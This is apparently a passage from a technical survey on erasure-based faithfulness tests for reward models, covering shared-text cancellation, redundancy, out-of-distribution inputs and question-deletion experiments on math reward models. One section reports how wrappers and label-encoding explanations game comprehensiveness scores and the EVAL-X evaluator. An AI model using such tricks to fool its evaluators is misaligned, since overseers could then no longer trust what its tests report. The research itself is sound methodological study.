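When two responses share most of their text, a comprehensiveness test that deletes the text that differs gives the same result for every model, because the responses that remain are identical. The differing text is an obvious choice for deletion, since the reason for the preference should be there.

Deleting "four" and "six" from the two answers about planes turns both into "There are planes visible in the image." The inputs are now identical, so a deterministic model gives them the same score and the margin is zero. The comprehensiveness of the differing text is therefore the whole original margin, or 100 percent if the tester divides by that margin. This is true whether the model counts the planes, ignores the image, or has random weights.

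The earlier result for erasing both responses completely is a special case of this one. Keeping only the shared text is the same as deleting every difference, so the sufficiency of the shared text also always equals the whole margin.

In practice, a small margin can remain where there should be none. Padding can cause this, as noted earlier, and so can numerical precision when the software scores the two inputs in separate runs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored three models on another type of graphics processor with more precise arithmetic, and the new scores correlated at 0.9996 or higher with the old ones. That is excellent for most purposes, but it allows a typical discrepancy of nearly 3 percent of the scores' standard deviation, which could be noticeable next to a very small margin.

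The test also has to delete the number from the text itself, because blanking out the number's vector halfway through a left-to-right network would leave information about it in the vectors for later words such as "planes" and "image". Researchers who work with the network's internal vectors can swap them between the two inputs instead of deleting anything, as *reward-lens* does.

Deleting differences does become informative when the responses differ in several places and the tester deletes one difference at a time. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues print a pair well suited to this test. The prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant the example "A restaurant in Paris" is. The original answer says at one point that only two of the five are in Paris. The revised answer corrects this to three and adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary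 capital".

A reward model could score the revision higher because of the correction, which can be checked only against the table, or because of the added remark. Deleting the two counts but leaving the remark would show how much of the margin depended on the correction. If the margin hardly changed, the model probably scored the revision higher for some other reason.

### Keeping only the differences

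The opposite erasure removes everything that the inputs share. For the answers about planes, it removes the image, the question and seven of the eight words, so the model scores only "four" against "six". The resulting margin, B(d⁺) − B(d⁻), varies from model to model, so the test's result is at least not fixed in advance.

However, the answer is hard to use because the model learned to score complete responses, and its scores for single words may reflect little more than how common they are. If it scores "four" 0.4 points higher than "six", that doesn't mean it would score "There are four planes visible in the image" higher than the same sentence with "six" without the image, because the number's effect on the score depends on the words around it.

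It is better to erase only the prompt. The differing words then remain in their original sentences, and the change in margin is the interaction between the prompt and the complete responses, which is closer to what most testers want to know. The input is still unusual because it has no question, but it is no longer a fragment.

### Deleting a shared phrase from one side

Testers can also get misleading results by erasing text from one response at a time. Suppose both responses end with "I hope this helps!" and the model gives 0.5 points for this line wherever it appears. The chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.5.

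| Where the line is erased | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Chosen response only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Rejected response only | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both responses | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Erasing the line from the chosen response makes the line look like the entire reason for the preference. Erasing it from the rejected response makes it seem to have weakened the preference. Only the last row correctly shows that the line had no effect on this model's preference.

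Attribution methods can have the same problem. Oprea and Bâra, for example, explain reward models with LIME and with SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. If such a method explains one score at a time, it may correctly rank "I hope this helps!" among the most important tokens in both responses. But if a comprehensiveness test then erased these tokens from both responses, the margin would not change, so the tokens help explain each score but not why one response is preferred.

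If a method assigns a number to each token, the tester can take a shared token's value in the chosen input and subtract its value in the rejected input. In the example, this gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A token with a large difference interacts with the text that differs between the two inputs.

### Judges that read both responses together

A(s) cancels because the margin is the difference between two separately computed scores. A generative judge that reads both responses at once does not score them separately. Chen and colleagues built RightDiff, a judge of this type, for close comparisons. It lists the differences between the two responses, quoting the relevant words from each, and labels each difference material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, checks both responses against them, and picks a winner.

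RightDiff's instructions for labelling differences contain an interaction in the sense used above. A difference in length or formatting counts as immaterial unless the prompt specifically asks for it, so the same difference can matter under one prompt and not under another.

If a tester deletes every difference, such a judge receives two identical answers. RightDiff still has to pick A or B, and its choice might depend only on which answer comes first, so the zero margin is not guaranteed. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results restores the zero margin, because each response then gets any first-position advantage once. Shared text can still affect a judge in more ways than it can affect a scalar model, because it can combine with both responses at once.

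### Small margins

The fraction of the margin lost becomes unreliable when the original margin is close to zero, as it may usually be when the two responses share most of their text.

Averaging the percentage loss in margin over a few hundred close pairs would mostly average noise, because a small measurement error can change the percentage a lot when the original margin is small. Suppose a margin falls from 2.0 to 1.0, a loss of 50 percent. If measurement error shifts the original margin by 0.05 in either direction, the loss comes out between 49 and 51 percent. A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 is also a loss of 50 percent, but the same error gives anything from 0 to 67 percent.

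For close pairs, testers can report either the margin or the Bradley-Terry probability with little risk of hiding an effect, because the logistic curve is almost straight near a margin of zero. The risk is greater for easy pairs.

Responses that share most of their text don't always get similar scores. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared how much several reward models' scores differed between responses at different edit distances. A generative reward model without access to the correct answer showed no meaningful score differences when the edit distance was small. The same type of model with access to the correct answer did distinguish such responses, as did a verifier for reasoning tasks. Small score differences may therefore reflect the model's lack of information as much as the similarity of the text.

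When a model is trained with GRPO, a small reward margin between two nearly identical responses can influence training as much as a large one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, the response with the higher reward therefore gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether their rewards differ by 3 or 0.03.

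*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) criticises reward models for this kind of preference, arguing that giving different scores to equally good responses is oversensitivity rather than a useful ability to discriminate. If two responses are equally good, it doesn't matter which one scores 0.03 higher, so the model doesn't lose accuracy if erasing the prompt reverses their order.

### Which results are derived and which are measured

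No published study appears to report comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores for a reward model's margins on preference pairs. Researchers still mostly apply both tests to classifiers, as DeYoung and colleagues did. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) is a recent example.

Studies that explain reward models tend to use other measures. In one *RewardExplainer* test, an evaluator reads a proposed reason for the scores and predicts which of two responses that reason would favour. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) rewrites responses and records whether the model's preference changes.

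The cancellation of shared text, the free offset and the zero margin after deleting every difference follow from algebra, so they hold without experiment for any deterministic model that scores the two inputs separately. Measuring how large the interaction is in real reward models, or how often erasing the prompt reverses a preference between close responses, takes experiments. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski similarly warn that their proof shows training leaves the offset free, but doesn't predict how a trained model will score a response under the wrong prompt.

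### Better ways to run the test

The simplest improvement is to erase the same span from both inputs and measure the change in margin. This is easy for the prompt. For text inside the responses, the tester must first work out which words correspond. A standard edit-distance algorithm can do this by finding the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one response into the other.

Alignment works well for the egg and the planes, where one word replaces another, but less well for looser revisions. Even the "minimal" revisions of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues changed about 1,100 characters on average. When two models write their responses independently, an alignment algorithm will mostly match common words such as "the" and "is". Deleting those from both responses would damage the sentences without testing anything interesting. For such pairs, erasing only the prompt is more sensible.

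Paraphrases cause a different problem. "Cool it in cold water" and "put it under the cold tap" give the same advice, but their tokens differ, so a reward model may score them differently. The shared part cancels exactly only when the wording is identical.

A judge such as RightDiff could help find corresponding passages, since it quotes the relevant words from both responses. Chen and colleagues discarded every example from its training data with a quotation that did not appear word for word in the response. A tester who used this method would need to keep the differences that the judge calls immaterial. Length and formatting may be poor reasons for a preference, but they are among the features most likely to influence a reward model that ignores the prompt.

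Reversals are worth reporting for close pairs too. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because any transformation that preserves the order is good enough for later optimisation. In an example about exam advice from Jiang and colleagues' experiments, making the preferred response vaguer lowered its score but left it ahead, while making it encourage cheating reversed the preference. A table of score changes would show a fall in both cases, while a reversal count would include only the second.

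It helps to count reversals in each direction, because accuracy can stay almost the same even when the prompt affects many rankings. Suppose a model ranks 62 of 100 close pairs correctly, and 60 after the tester erases the prompt. If 12 correct rankings became wrong and 10 wrong ones became correct, erasing the prompt changed 22 of the model's preferences.

Those 22 reversals need a baseline, because almost any edit can reverse a very small margin. The tester can get one by rewording the prompt without changing its meaning and counting the reversals again. The original 22 are weak evidence about whether the model uses the prompt's content if rewording reverses 20 preferences, but much stronger evidence if it reverses only 3.

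Results for close pairs should be reported separately. Suppose a benchmark has 80 pairs with little overlap, where erasing the prompt lowers the average margin from 2.5 to 2.0, and 20 close pairs, where it lowers the average from 0.4 to 0.1. The model loses 20 percent of its margin on the first group and 75 percent on the close pairs. Pooling all 100 pairs gives a loss of 22 percent, because the close pairs contribute little to the total margin.

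In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) grouped response pairs by similarity for a different purpose. They represented each response's meaning as a vector and used a cosine similarity of 0.8 to separate similar pairs from dissimilar ones. They found many more similar pairs in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. A measure of shared words suits an erasure test better, because two paraphrases can be close in meaning without sharing any text that cancels.

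Measures of text overlap can mislead. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' data, response pairs written by different models had less than half the Jaccard similarity of pairs sampled from one model, yet slightly fewer character edits separated them. Edit distance tends to grow with response length, so comparisons between datasets should divide it by length. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports values of 0.39 to 0.41 on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, between its chosen and rejected responses, and takes this as evidence that they are close in style. But overlap at that level leaves more than half the words unmatched, so the responses could still differ a lot in style.

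Groups of response pairs that share different amounts of text may also differ in topic and difficulty, especially if they come from different datasets. The four datasets of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they all use the same prompts. A tester could erase those prompts and compare how much the margin changes for independently written responses, repeated samples from one model, and edited pairs.

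## What deleting text assumes

Removing the prompt to measure a margin creates a different input, which the tester has to choose. The tester might present the responses alone, or put filler tokens or a different question before them. Shared text cancels in every case, but the size of the fall in margin can differ a lot depending on the choice. Treating that fall as the prompt's contribution also requires an assumption about how the network combines the parts of its input.

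### Parts that don't contribute separately

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sorts existing tests of faithfulness by what they assume. Some tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Others assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Erasure tests rest on the "linearity assumption", which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse the linearity assumption.

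This assumption fails when text is redundant. Suppose a reward model compares two answers to the question "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" One is "For a soft yolk, boil the egg for six minutes", and the other is the same sentence with "ten" instead of "six". The model uses "soft yolk" from both the question and the answer, but needs only one of the two copies to rank the six-minute answer higher.

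| Where "soft yolk" is erased | Margin | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.2 | 0 |
| Question only | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Both answers only | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Question and both answers | −0.3 | 1.5 |

If the copies contributed independently, erasing the phrase everywhere would lower the margin by 0.2 instead of 1.5. A tester who erased only the question would wrongly conclude that the model hardly uses it.

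Adding up the effects of separate deletions can also overstate how much the text matters. Suppose the prompt is "Six people are coming to breakfast and each eats two eggs. How many should I buy?" and the model scores "Twelve" one point above "Eight". It needs both numbers to work this out, so erasing either one removes the whole margin. The two drops add up to 2.0, twice the original margin.

Edin and colleagues show the same two effects using two models with four features each. One adds 0.7 if feature 1 or 2 is present and 0.3 if feature 3 or 4 is present. The other adds each amount only if both features in the pair are present. Both output 1.0 when all four features are present, but the highest average comprehensiveness any explanation can reach is 0.6 for the "or" model and 0.925 for the "and" model.

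The independence assumption fails in a more basic way for reward models. Any model that uses its prompt to rank responses violates it, because independent contributions would leave no interaction between prompt and response. Comparing the margins with and without the whole prompt is still legitimate, since subtracting one margin from another doesn't require independence. But the difference shouldn't be read as the prompt's share of the preference or added to the shares of other segments.

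Testers can check for redundancy by erasing the copies separately and then together, as in the table. When an attribution method chooses which tokens to erase, a second copy may become important only after the first is gone. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) therefore recalculates the importance of the remaining tokens after each round of erasure.

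Carton and colleagues delete increasing numbers of random tokens from a rationale and plot how quickly its sufficiency and comprehensiveness decline. They found that tokens were less redundant and more dependent on each other in tasks that pair a document with a question or claim than in tasks with a single text. A reward model's input is more like the input in the paired tasks, so it may contain many tokens that work only in combination.

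### What the model receives instead

Erasure methods differ in what they preserve. For a test that erases the user's question, the main differences are these:

| Method | Length and positions | Chat template | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user turn with its markers | Change | Broken | No |
| Leave an empty user turn | Change | Intact | Rarely |
| Fill the turn with mask or padding tokens | Stay the same | Intact | No |
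| Substitute a neutral instruction | Usually change | Intact | Yes |
| Substitute text from other examples | Usually change | Intact | Yes |
| Weaken the tokens' vectors (soft erasure) | Stay the same | Intact | No |

Deleting text shortens the input and shifts every token after the deletion to an earlier position. If the model encodes distances between tokens, deleting the whole prompt leaves the distances within the response unchanged, but cutting words from the middle of the prompt brings the text on either side of the cut closer together.

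Length matters more when the software truncates inputs, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's did by dropping everything after the first 4,096 tokens. With a 3,500-token prompt, a model with this limit would receive only about the first 600 tokens of a 1,000-token response. When the tester deletes the prompt, the model receives the whole response, and the margin may change because of text at the end that was previously cut off.

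Deleting the user turn together with its markers leaves an assistant message with no user message before it. A chat template may reject such a conversation, or it may insert a default system message, which adds text the tester didn't intend. The tester can easily catch this by printing the final token sequence before scoring.

An empty user turn keeps the template intact, but it represents a user who sent a blank message. The sensible reply is to ask what the user wants, so if one of the two responses asks a clarifying question, the reward model may score it higher for a reason unrelated to the original prompt.

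Mask tokens suit models such as BERT, which learned during pretraining to fill in masked words. Most reward models come from left-to-right language models that have no mask token, so testers use padding or another marker. Edin and colleagues used the end-of-sequence token for GPT-2, which has neither a mask nor a padding token. In a reward model, that token could signal that the conversation ended before the response began.

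Padding can also cause a software error that looks like a strong result. Suppose the scoring code finds the end of the response by searching for the first padding token. If the tester puts padding in the prompt, the code reads the score from a position before the response. In a left-to-right model, that position contains no information about the response, so both responses get the same score and the margin is zero. The prompt then appears to account for the entire original margin.

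A generic instruction such as "Please write a helpful reply" gives the model an ordinary conversation, but no instruction is neutral between all responses. This one probably favours a full answer over a terse one. Using several such instructions and reporting the spread of results would show how much the wording matters.

Text from other examples is also ordinary, but it brings its own content, so testers need to average over many samples. If they instead use a language model to fill the gap from the surrounding text, it may restore what they erased. For example, given "Boil the egg for six minutes", a language model will probably write a question about boiling eggs.

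Soft erasure weakens tokens instead of removing them, for example by setting a random half of the entries in each token's vector to zero. The tester can then weaken the tokens gradually and see where the margin starts to fall. However, the weakened vectors don't correspond to any word, and a small effect with half the entries zeroed may mean only that the remaining entries were enough to identify the words.

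*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, by Hase, Xie and Bansal, compares five methods of erasing tokens on two classification datasets. The researchers trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa as classifiers, then used every method to erase the same random 20, 50 or 80 percent of tokens. Because the erased tokens were the same, the researchers attributed any difference in accuracy between methods to how far the altered input was from the model's training data.

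The mask token and the attention mask did best. The attention mask leaves a token in place but stops the rest of the network from using it. Deletion lost up to 4.7 points more accuracy than the attention mask, and replacing tokens' vectors with zeros lost up to 10.5 points more than the mask token. Averaging over replacement text from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

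The poor result for replacement text is harder to interpret than the others, because fluent text can lower accuracy by supplying misleading evidence even if it isn't unusual input for the model. The results also don't transfer directly to prompts. In their later experiments on datasets that pair a query with a document, Hase and colleagues never erased the query, because it usually determines how the model should process the document. A test of whether a reward model uses its prompt erases this kind of text.

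### Inputs that the model never learned to score

The best-known objection to erasure is that it produces out-of-distribution inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues raised it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When performance drops after erasure, the tester can't tell whether the model lost information it needed or handles unfamiliar inputs badly.

Hase and colleagues don't think this version of the objection is strong enough. If a tester replaces some features in the input to a single trained model and the output changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar amounts to asking about a different model, trained on different data.

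Hase and colleagues object that a model's output on an unfamiliar input may not reflect what it learned from data. They imagine a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. Erasing the only word leaves a mask token, so every test compares the original prediction with the prediction for that token. The mask token never appeared in the classifier's training data, so the prediction for it depends largely on the model's design and on accidents such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues call an explanation "socially misaligned" when it conveys a different kind of information than people expect.

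The same applies to a reward model that always had a prompt during training. The model still computes a margin without one, m(∅), but no training example specified what that margin should be. Two training runs could produce models that agree on every ordinary pair but differ in m(∅), and the tester would report that one uses its prompt more than the other. Repeating the test on models trained with several seeds would show how serious this problem is, though few testers outside the developer can do that.

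Measuring the margin cancels any effect of unfamiliarity that is the same for both responses, but the effect can differ between them. With the question deleted, a long answer that explains its own context may look more normal than a short one, which would shift the margin towards the long answer.

### Replies to the objection and their costs

Hooker and colleagues' solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), erases the features that an explanation ranks highest and trains a new model on the altered data. If the new model's accuracy falls, the erased features carried information that it couldn't get elsewhere. Retraining doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature has been erased.

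ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each explanation method and each amount of erasure. Madsen and colleagues add that it leaks the correct label, because if the explanation of a known label decides which tokens are removed, the gaps can reveal that label. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), a separate critique, reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores.

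The biggest problem with retraining is that it tests a different model. Suppose a reward model with prompts predicts 75 percent of preferences correctly, and a second model trained without prompts predicts 70 percent. This would show that most preferences in the dataset are predictable from the responses alone, but the first model might still use the prompt in every prediction. Carton and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a rationale's "incidental" fidelity to an existing model and its "potential" fidelity once a model has adapted to it.

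Another reply is to train the model on both complete and erased inputs from the start. Hase and colleagues did this by adding to each training batch a copy of every example with most of its tokens erased and its label unchanged. Average accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on erased inputs rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the differences between erasure methods almost disappeared.

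This training also changed the faithfulness scores. On BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions, Hase and colleagues tried random sets of tokens and kept the best. These had a comprehensiveness of 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for models trained on erased inputs. They argue that high scores are easier to obtain when the inputs are unfamiliar, because it is easier to find tokens whose removal drives the model's confidence to zero. An ordinary model's high comprehensiveness score may therefore depend a good deal on how unfamiliar the erased input is.

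Madsen and colleagues extended the idea to any amount of masking. They left half of each training batch intact and masked a random share of tokens, from 0 to 100 percent, in each example in the other half. This didn't reduce performance on complete inputs on 16 datasets. However, training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and some runs on two synthetic datasets failed to converge.

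They also checked whether training with masking made masked inputs in-distribution. When every token is masked, a model should do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than this baseline, but models trained with masking did not. In a statistical test on the models' internal vectors, masked inputs consistently looked in-distribution only after training with masking. Such a test can reject the claim that an input is in-distribution but can't prove it.

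Madsen and colleagues built their method for masked language models such as RoBERTa and say it doesn't directly apply to left-to-right models. They suggest masking random input tokens while training a left-to-right model, or telling an instruction-following model that some content has been redacted. A tester could try the second option on a generative judge without training anything.

For a scalar reward model, the natural version would add a copy of each preference pair with the prompt removed and the label unchanged. The model would learn to predict the preference from the responses alone, which would give m(∅) a clear meaning. But the extra pairs would also train the model to use the same surface cues that a prompt-blind model relies on, and it might then use them even when the prompt is present. The test results would apply only to the model trained this way, so the developer would have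 to deploy that model.

Using natural replacement text requires no training, so testers can apply it to models released by others. The result is less clear, though. If testers replace the original question with a real but unrelated one, the margin may change because the model has lost the original question or because it is responding to the new one.

### Scores that mislead

A score may not be meaningful even when the inputs are familiar to the model. Carton and colleagues found that, in five of six datasets, the rationales people marked were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forest models, although RoBERTa was more accurate. A tester who compared raw sufficiency would have thought the more accurate classifier relied less on the right evidence.

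Part of the problem is the model's default answer. When Carton and colleagues compared each score with the result for an empty input, some of their findings changed. In a fact-checking dataset, comprehensiveness had differed greatly between claims the evidence supported and claims it refuted, but this difference mostly disappeared after the comparison. In film reviews the difference remained, so the default answer couldn't explain it there.

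A reward model's default is the response it ranks higher without a prompt. If the prompt also favours the default, erasing the prompt leaves the ranking unchanged, and the prompt looks unnecessary. If the prompt favours the other response, erasing it reverses the ranking. The proportion of each kind of pair in a benchmark can therefore determine how much a model seems to use its prompt. Reporting the two groups separately would make this visible.

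Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared averaged erasure scores across models without adjusting for each model's best and worst possible scores. On a news dataset, the correlation between model rankings before and after this adjustment was only 0.25 for comprehensiveness. For rankings of explanation methods, the correlation was 0.90.

Even an approximate search for those limits is slow. Edin and colleagues needed about ten minutes for one 512-token input to BERT, which has 110 million parameters. The time grows in proportion to model size, so an 8-billion-parameter reward model would need around 12 hours for one input of that length on the same hardware, and each preference pair has two inputs. Some datasets also need a much wider search.

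Developers can also game the scores. Hsia and colleagues trained a small network to recognise whether an input was complete, contained only the rationale, or had the rationale removed. Complete inputs went to the original classifier. For the others, a wrapper set the classifier's confidence to 1 when only the rationale was present and to 0 when the rationale was missing.

On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of one explanation method from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's accuracy or its explanations for complete reviews. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while the best genuine method in the comparison scored 0.38 without it.

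The same trick would make a reward model that ignores its prompt appear to rely on it completely. Suppose the model gets an added rule that scores every response zero when the prompt is missing. Its rankings of ordinary inputs don't change, so it still ignores the prompt. But erasing the prompt now removes the whole margin between responses, which the test counts as complete reliance on the prompt.

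A model could also learn nearly the same rule by accident if its training data happened to include blank prompts followed by equally bad responses. Substituting a real prompt is less likely to trigger such a rule than leaving the prompt blank.

Using a separate model to evaluate explanations doesn't prevent gaming either. EVAL-X is trained on randomly masked inputs to judge whether highlighted words support a label. Hsia and colleagues got the best possible scores from EVAL-X with explanations that only encoded the predicted label. For example, a highlighted full stop could stand for "positive" and a comma for "negative".

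### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a four-feature model in which different explanations score best on sufficiency and on comprehensiveness. They also apply a third criterion, infidelity, which measures how well an explanation's importance values predict the changes in score when features are altered. One explanation gives the features values of 12, 3, 2 and 1, which are exactly the falls in score from erasing each feature alone. It has a perfect infidelity of 0, yet its top two features do worse than those of the two rival explanations on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Knowing the effect of erasing each feature alone isn't enough to predict the effect of erasing two together.

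Their study is mathematical and includes no experiments on trained models. They rewrite eight published criteria in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the score counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Some criteria check whether importance values match changes in the score. Others check whether disturbing the highlighted features changes the score, or whether those features are enough to preserve it.

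Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria disagree mostly because they test different claims, rather than because some of them measure the same thing badly. The tester therefore has to choose which claim to test and justify that choice by how people will use the explanation.

They illustrate this with the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor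 on the notice.

A prompt and a response have the same kind of joint effect. If the model gives a response 4 points only because it suits the prompt, an attribution method that divides joint effects equally assigns 2 of those points to the prompt, while erasing the prompt removes all 4. Both numbers are correct, but a developer who wants to know what would happen without the prompt needs the 4-point figure.

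The result also depends on what replaces the deleted text. Suppose a model's margin between two responses falls by 70 percent when the user's turn is left empty, but by only 20 percent when the turn contains "Please write a helpful reply". The model might rely heavily on the question but infer much of it from the responses when the conversation looks normal. Or it might hardly use the question and behave oddly when a message is blank. Trying more ways of erasing the question may not show which explanation is right, but replacing it with a question that makes the other response correct would, because only a model that uses the question should then reverse its ranking.

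## Removing the question

The simplest erasure test for a reward model is to delete the question and check whether the model still ranks the responses in the same order. Xu and colleagues did this with reward models that grade mathematical solutions, and the rankings changed little. They concluded that these models mostly judge whether a solution is coherent and rely much less on the question. Some of their other results are evidence against this conclusion.

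### The experiment

Xu and colleagues tested four reward models from 2024. Two are process reward models from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two, a process reward model and an outcome reward model, are both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from five benchmarks, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to competition mathematics (OlympiadBench). A separate language model, the policy, wrote several solutions to each problem.

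The researchers then deleted one part of the reward model's input at a time: the whole question, the first half of the solution's steps, the second half, or every step, which left only the final answer. In another condition they replaced the numbers in the question with random ones, and in a last one they swapped in the question from a different problem.

One of their three measures was the absolute change in score, |r − r*|, where r is the score for the complete input and r* the score for the altered one. For this measure, they used 32 solutions per question, a 1.5B policy and the smaller Skywork model. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. The paper plots the distributions of these changes but doesn't give a single average.

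Another measure was Spearman's rank correlation between the scores before and after the change, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A 7B policy wrote 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions per question. Deleting the question gave the highest correlation of all the changes tested. The correlation also rose with the number of solutions, which Xu and colleagues interpret as more consistent ranking. Some of that rise occurs because the expected Spearman correlation is lower in small samples. If two sets of normally distributed scores have a true correlation of 0.8, it is about 0.67 for 4 solutions and 0.77 for 32.

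The last measure was best-of-N accuracy, which is how often the highest-scoring of N solutions is correct. These are the averages over four benchmarks for the 7B policy and the 1.5B reward model:

| Input to the reward model | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and solution | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.5 |
| Question deleted | 65.3 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| First half of the solution deleted | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
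| Second half of the solution deleted | 65.0 | 64.2 | 64.6 |
| Question from another problem | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.4 |

With no selection at all, the policy's accuracy was 64.4 percent.

At N = 16, deleting the question lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, about a fifth of the 2.1 points that the reward model adds. The loss is half of the reward model's benefit at N = 4 and about a tenth at N = 8. Differences this small are hard to interpret. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, accuracy was slightly higher without the question for all three values of N, by between two and nine problems. This policy already solves most of the problems that it can solve, so these results are weak evidence about whether the reward model needs the question.

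The result is clearer with a weaker policy, a 1B Llama model, which solved 24.8 percent of the problems without selection and 35.2 percent when the outcome reward model picked from eight solutions. Deleting the question lowered this to 32.2 percent, erasing 29 percent of the gain. Deleting the first half of the solution instead also gave 32.2 percent, and deleting the second half gave 32.6 percent. Xu and colleagues call the loss from deleting the question minor, but it was about as large as the loss from deleting half the solution.

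### What happened when the numbers changed

The smaller Skywork model uses the question when there is one. A reward model that ignored the question would give a solution the same score whichever question came before it. Replacing the numbers in the question changed the Skywork model's scores more than deleting the question did, especially on GSM8K.

A good reward model should also produce this large change. If the numbers in the question are different, a solution that was correct is usually now wrong, so its score should fall.

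Random numbers may make some questions absurd, and the model might lower every score after an absurd question. Such a prompt offset would not show whether the model compares the question with the solution. An offset cannot change which solution scores highest, so the best-of-N results rule out this explanation for questions taken from other problems. A model that ignored the question would have kept its full accuracy when the question was replaced or removed. With the wrong question, the Llama outcome model's picks from eight solutions were correct 24.0 percent of the time, slightly worse than no selection. The larger Skywork model fell from 66.7 to 64.4 percent with the wrong question, the same as no selection, but still reached 65.8 percent with no question.

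Part of the disagreement is about the word "consistency", which Xu and colleagues use both for steps that agree with each other and for a solution that agrees with its question. A model that isn't given the question can check only whether the steps agree with each other.

For that check, a reward model might only compare the numbers in the solution with those in the question, without working out what the question means. The answer-only condition is some evidence for this, since a model that could solve the problem itself wouldn't need the steps to judge the answer. The evidence is not strong, because a bare answer is also unlike the full solutions in the model's training data. A stronger test would keep every number in the question but change how they relate, for instance by replacing "gives 8 pencils away" with "finds 8 more pencils". A model that only matches numbers would still give the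 old solution a high score.

### Solutions that restate the problem

A mathematical solution often repeats most of its question. Take the problem "Mia buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 8 pencils away. How many are left?" and three solutions:

- A: "3 boxes of 12 pencils make 36. She gives 8 away, so 28 are left."
- B: "3 boxes of 12 pencils make 34. She gives 8 away, so 26 are left."
- C: "3 boxes of 12 pencils make 36. She gives 6 away, so 30 are left."

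B contains a calculation error, which anyone can see without the question. C misreads the question, and nothing in its text reveals this. A careful reward model might give these scores:

| Solution | Original question | No question | Question changed to "gives 6 pencils away" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B, wrong sum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C, misread number | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

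This model uses the question correctly. But if the policy writes only solutions like A and B, deleting the question changes neither the scores nor the ranking, while changing the number lowers A's score by 0.8. Xu and colleagues also found that deleting the question had small effects and changing numbers had larger ones, so this pattern is compatible with a reward model that uses the question correctly.

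The argument can be put more generally. Suppose an ideal reward model receives a solution y with no question, and has to estimate the probability that y is correct. It must average over the questions x that y might be answering:

P(y is correct | y) = Σₓ P(x | y) · P(y is correct | x, y)

If y restates its question accurately, almost all of the probability P(x | y) falls on that question, so the average is almost the same as the score with the question present. Even a perfect reward model can therefore do just as well when the tester deletes the question.

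Deleting the question should matter more when the policy misreads questions or skips the setup. That may be why the Llama results show a larger loss, since a 1B policy probably misreads more often than a 7B one trained for mathematics. But the reward models also differ, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation. Testers could check it by sorting the wrong solutions into calculation errors and misreadings, then measuring the effect of deletion on each group.

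### The debate over hypothesis-only models

Researchers in natural language inference (NLI) had much the same argument some years earlier. An NLI model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In 2018 several groups trained models on the hypotheses alone. The models did far better than chance, even though the task makes no sense without the premise.

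The cause was the way people had written the data. For SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, crowdworkers saw a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. They tended to use words such as "no" and "sleeping" in hypotheses that contradicted the premise, so a model could often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Many researchers then suspected that models trained on both sentences were taking the same shortcut.

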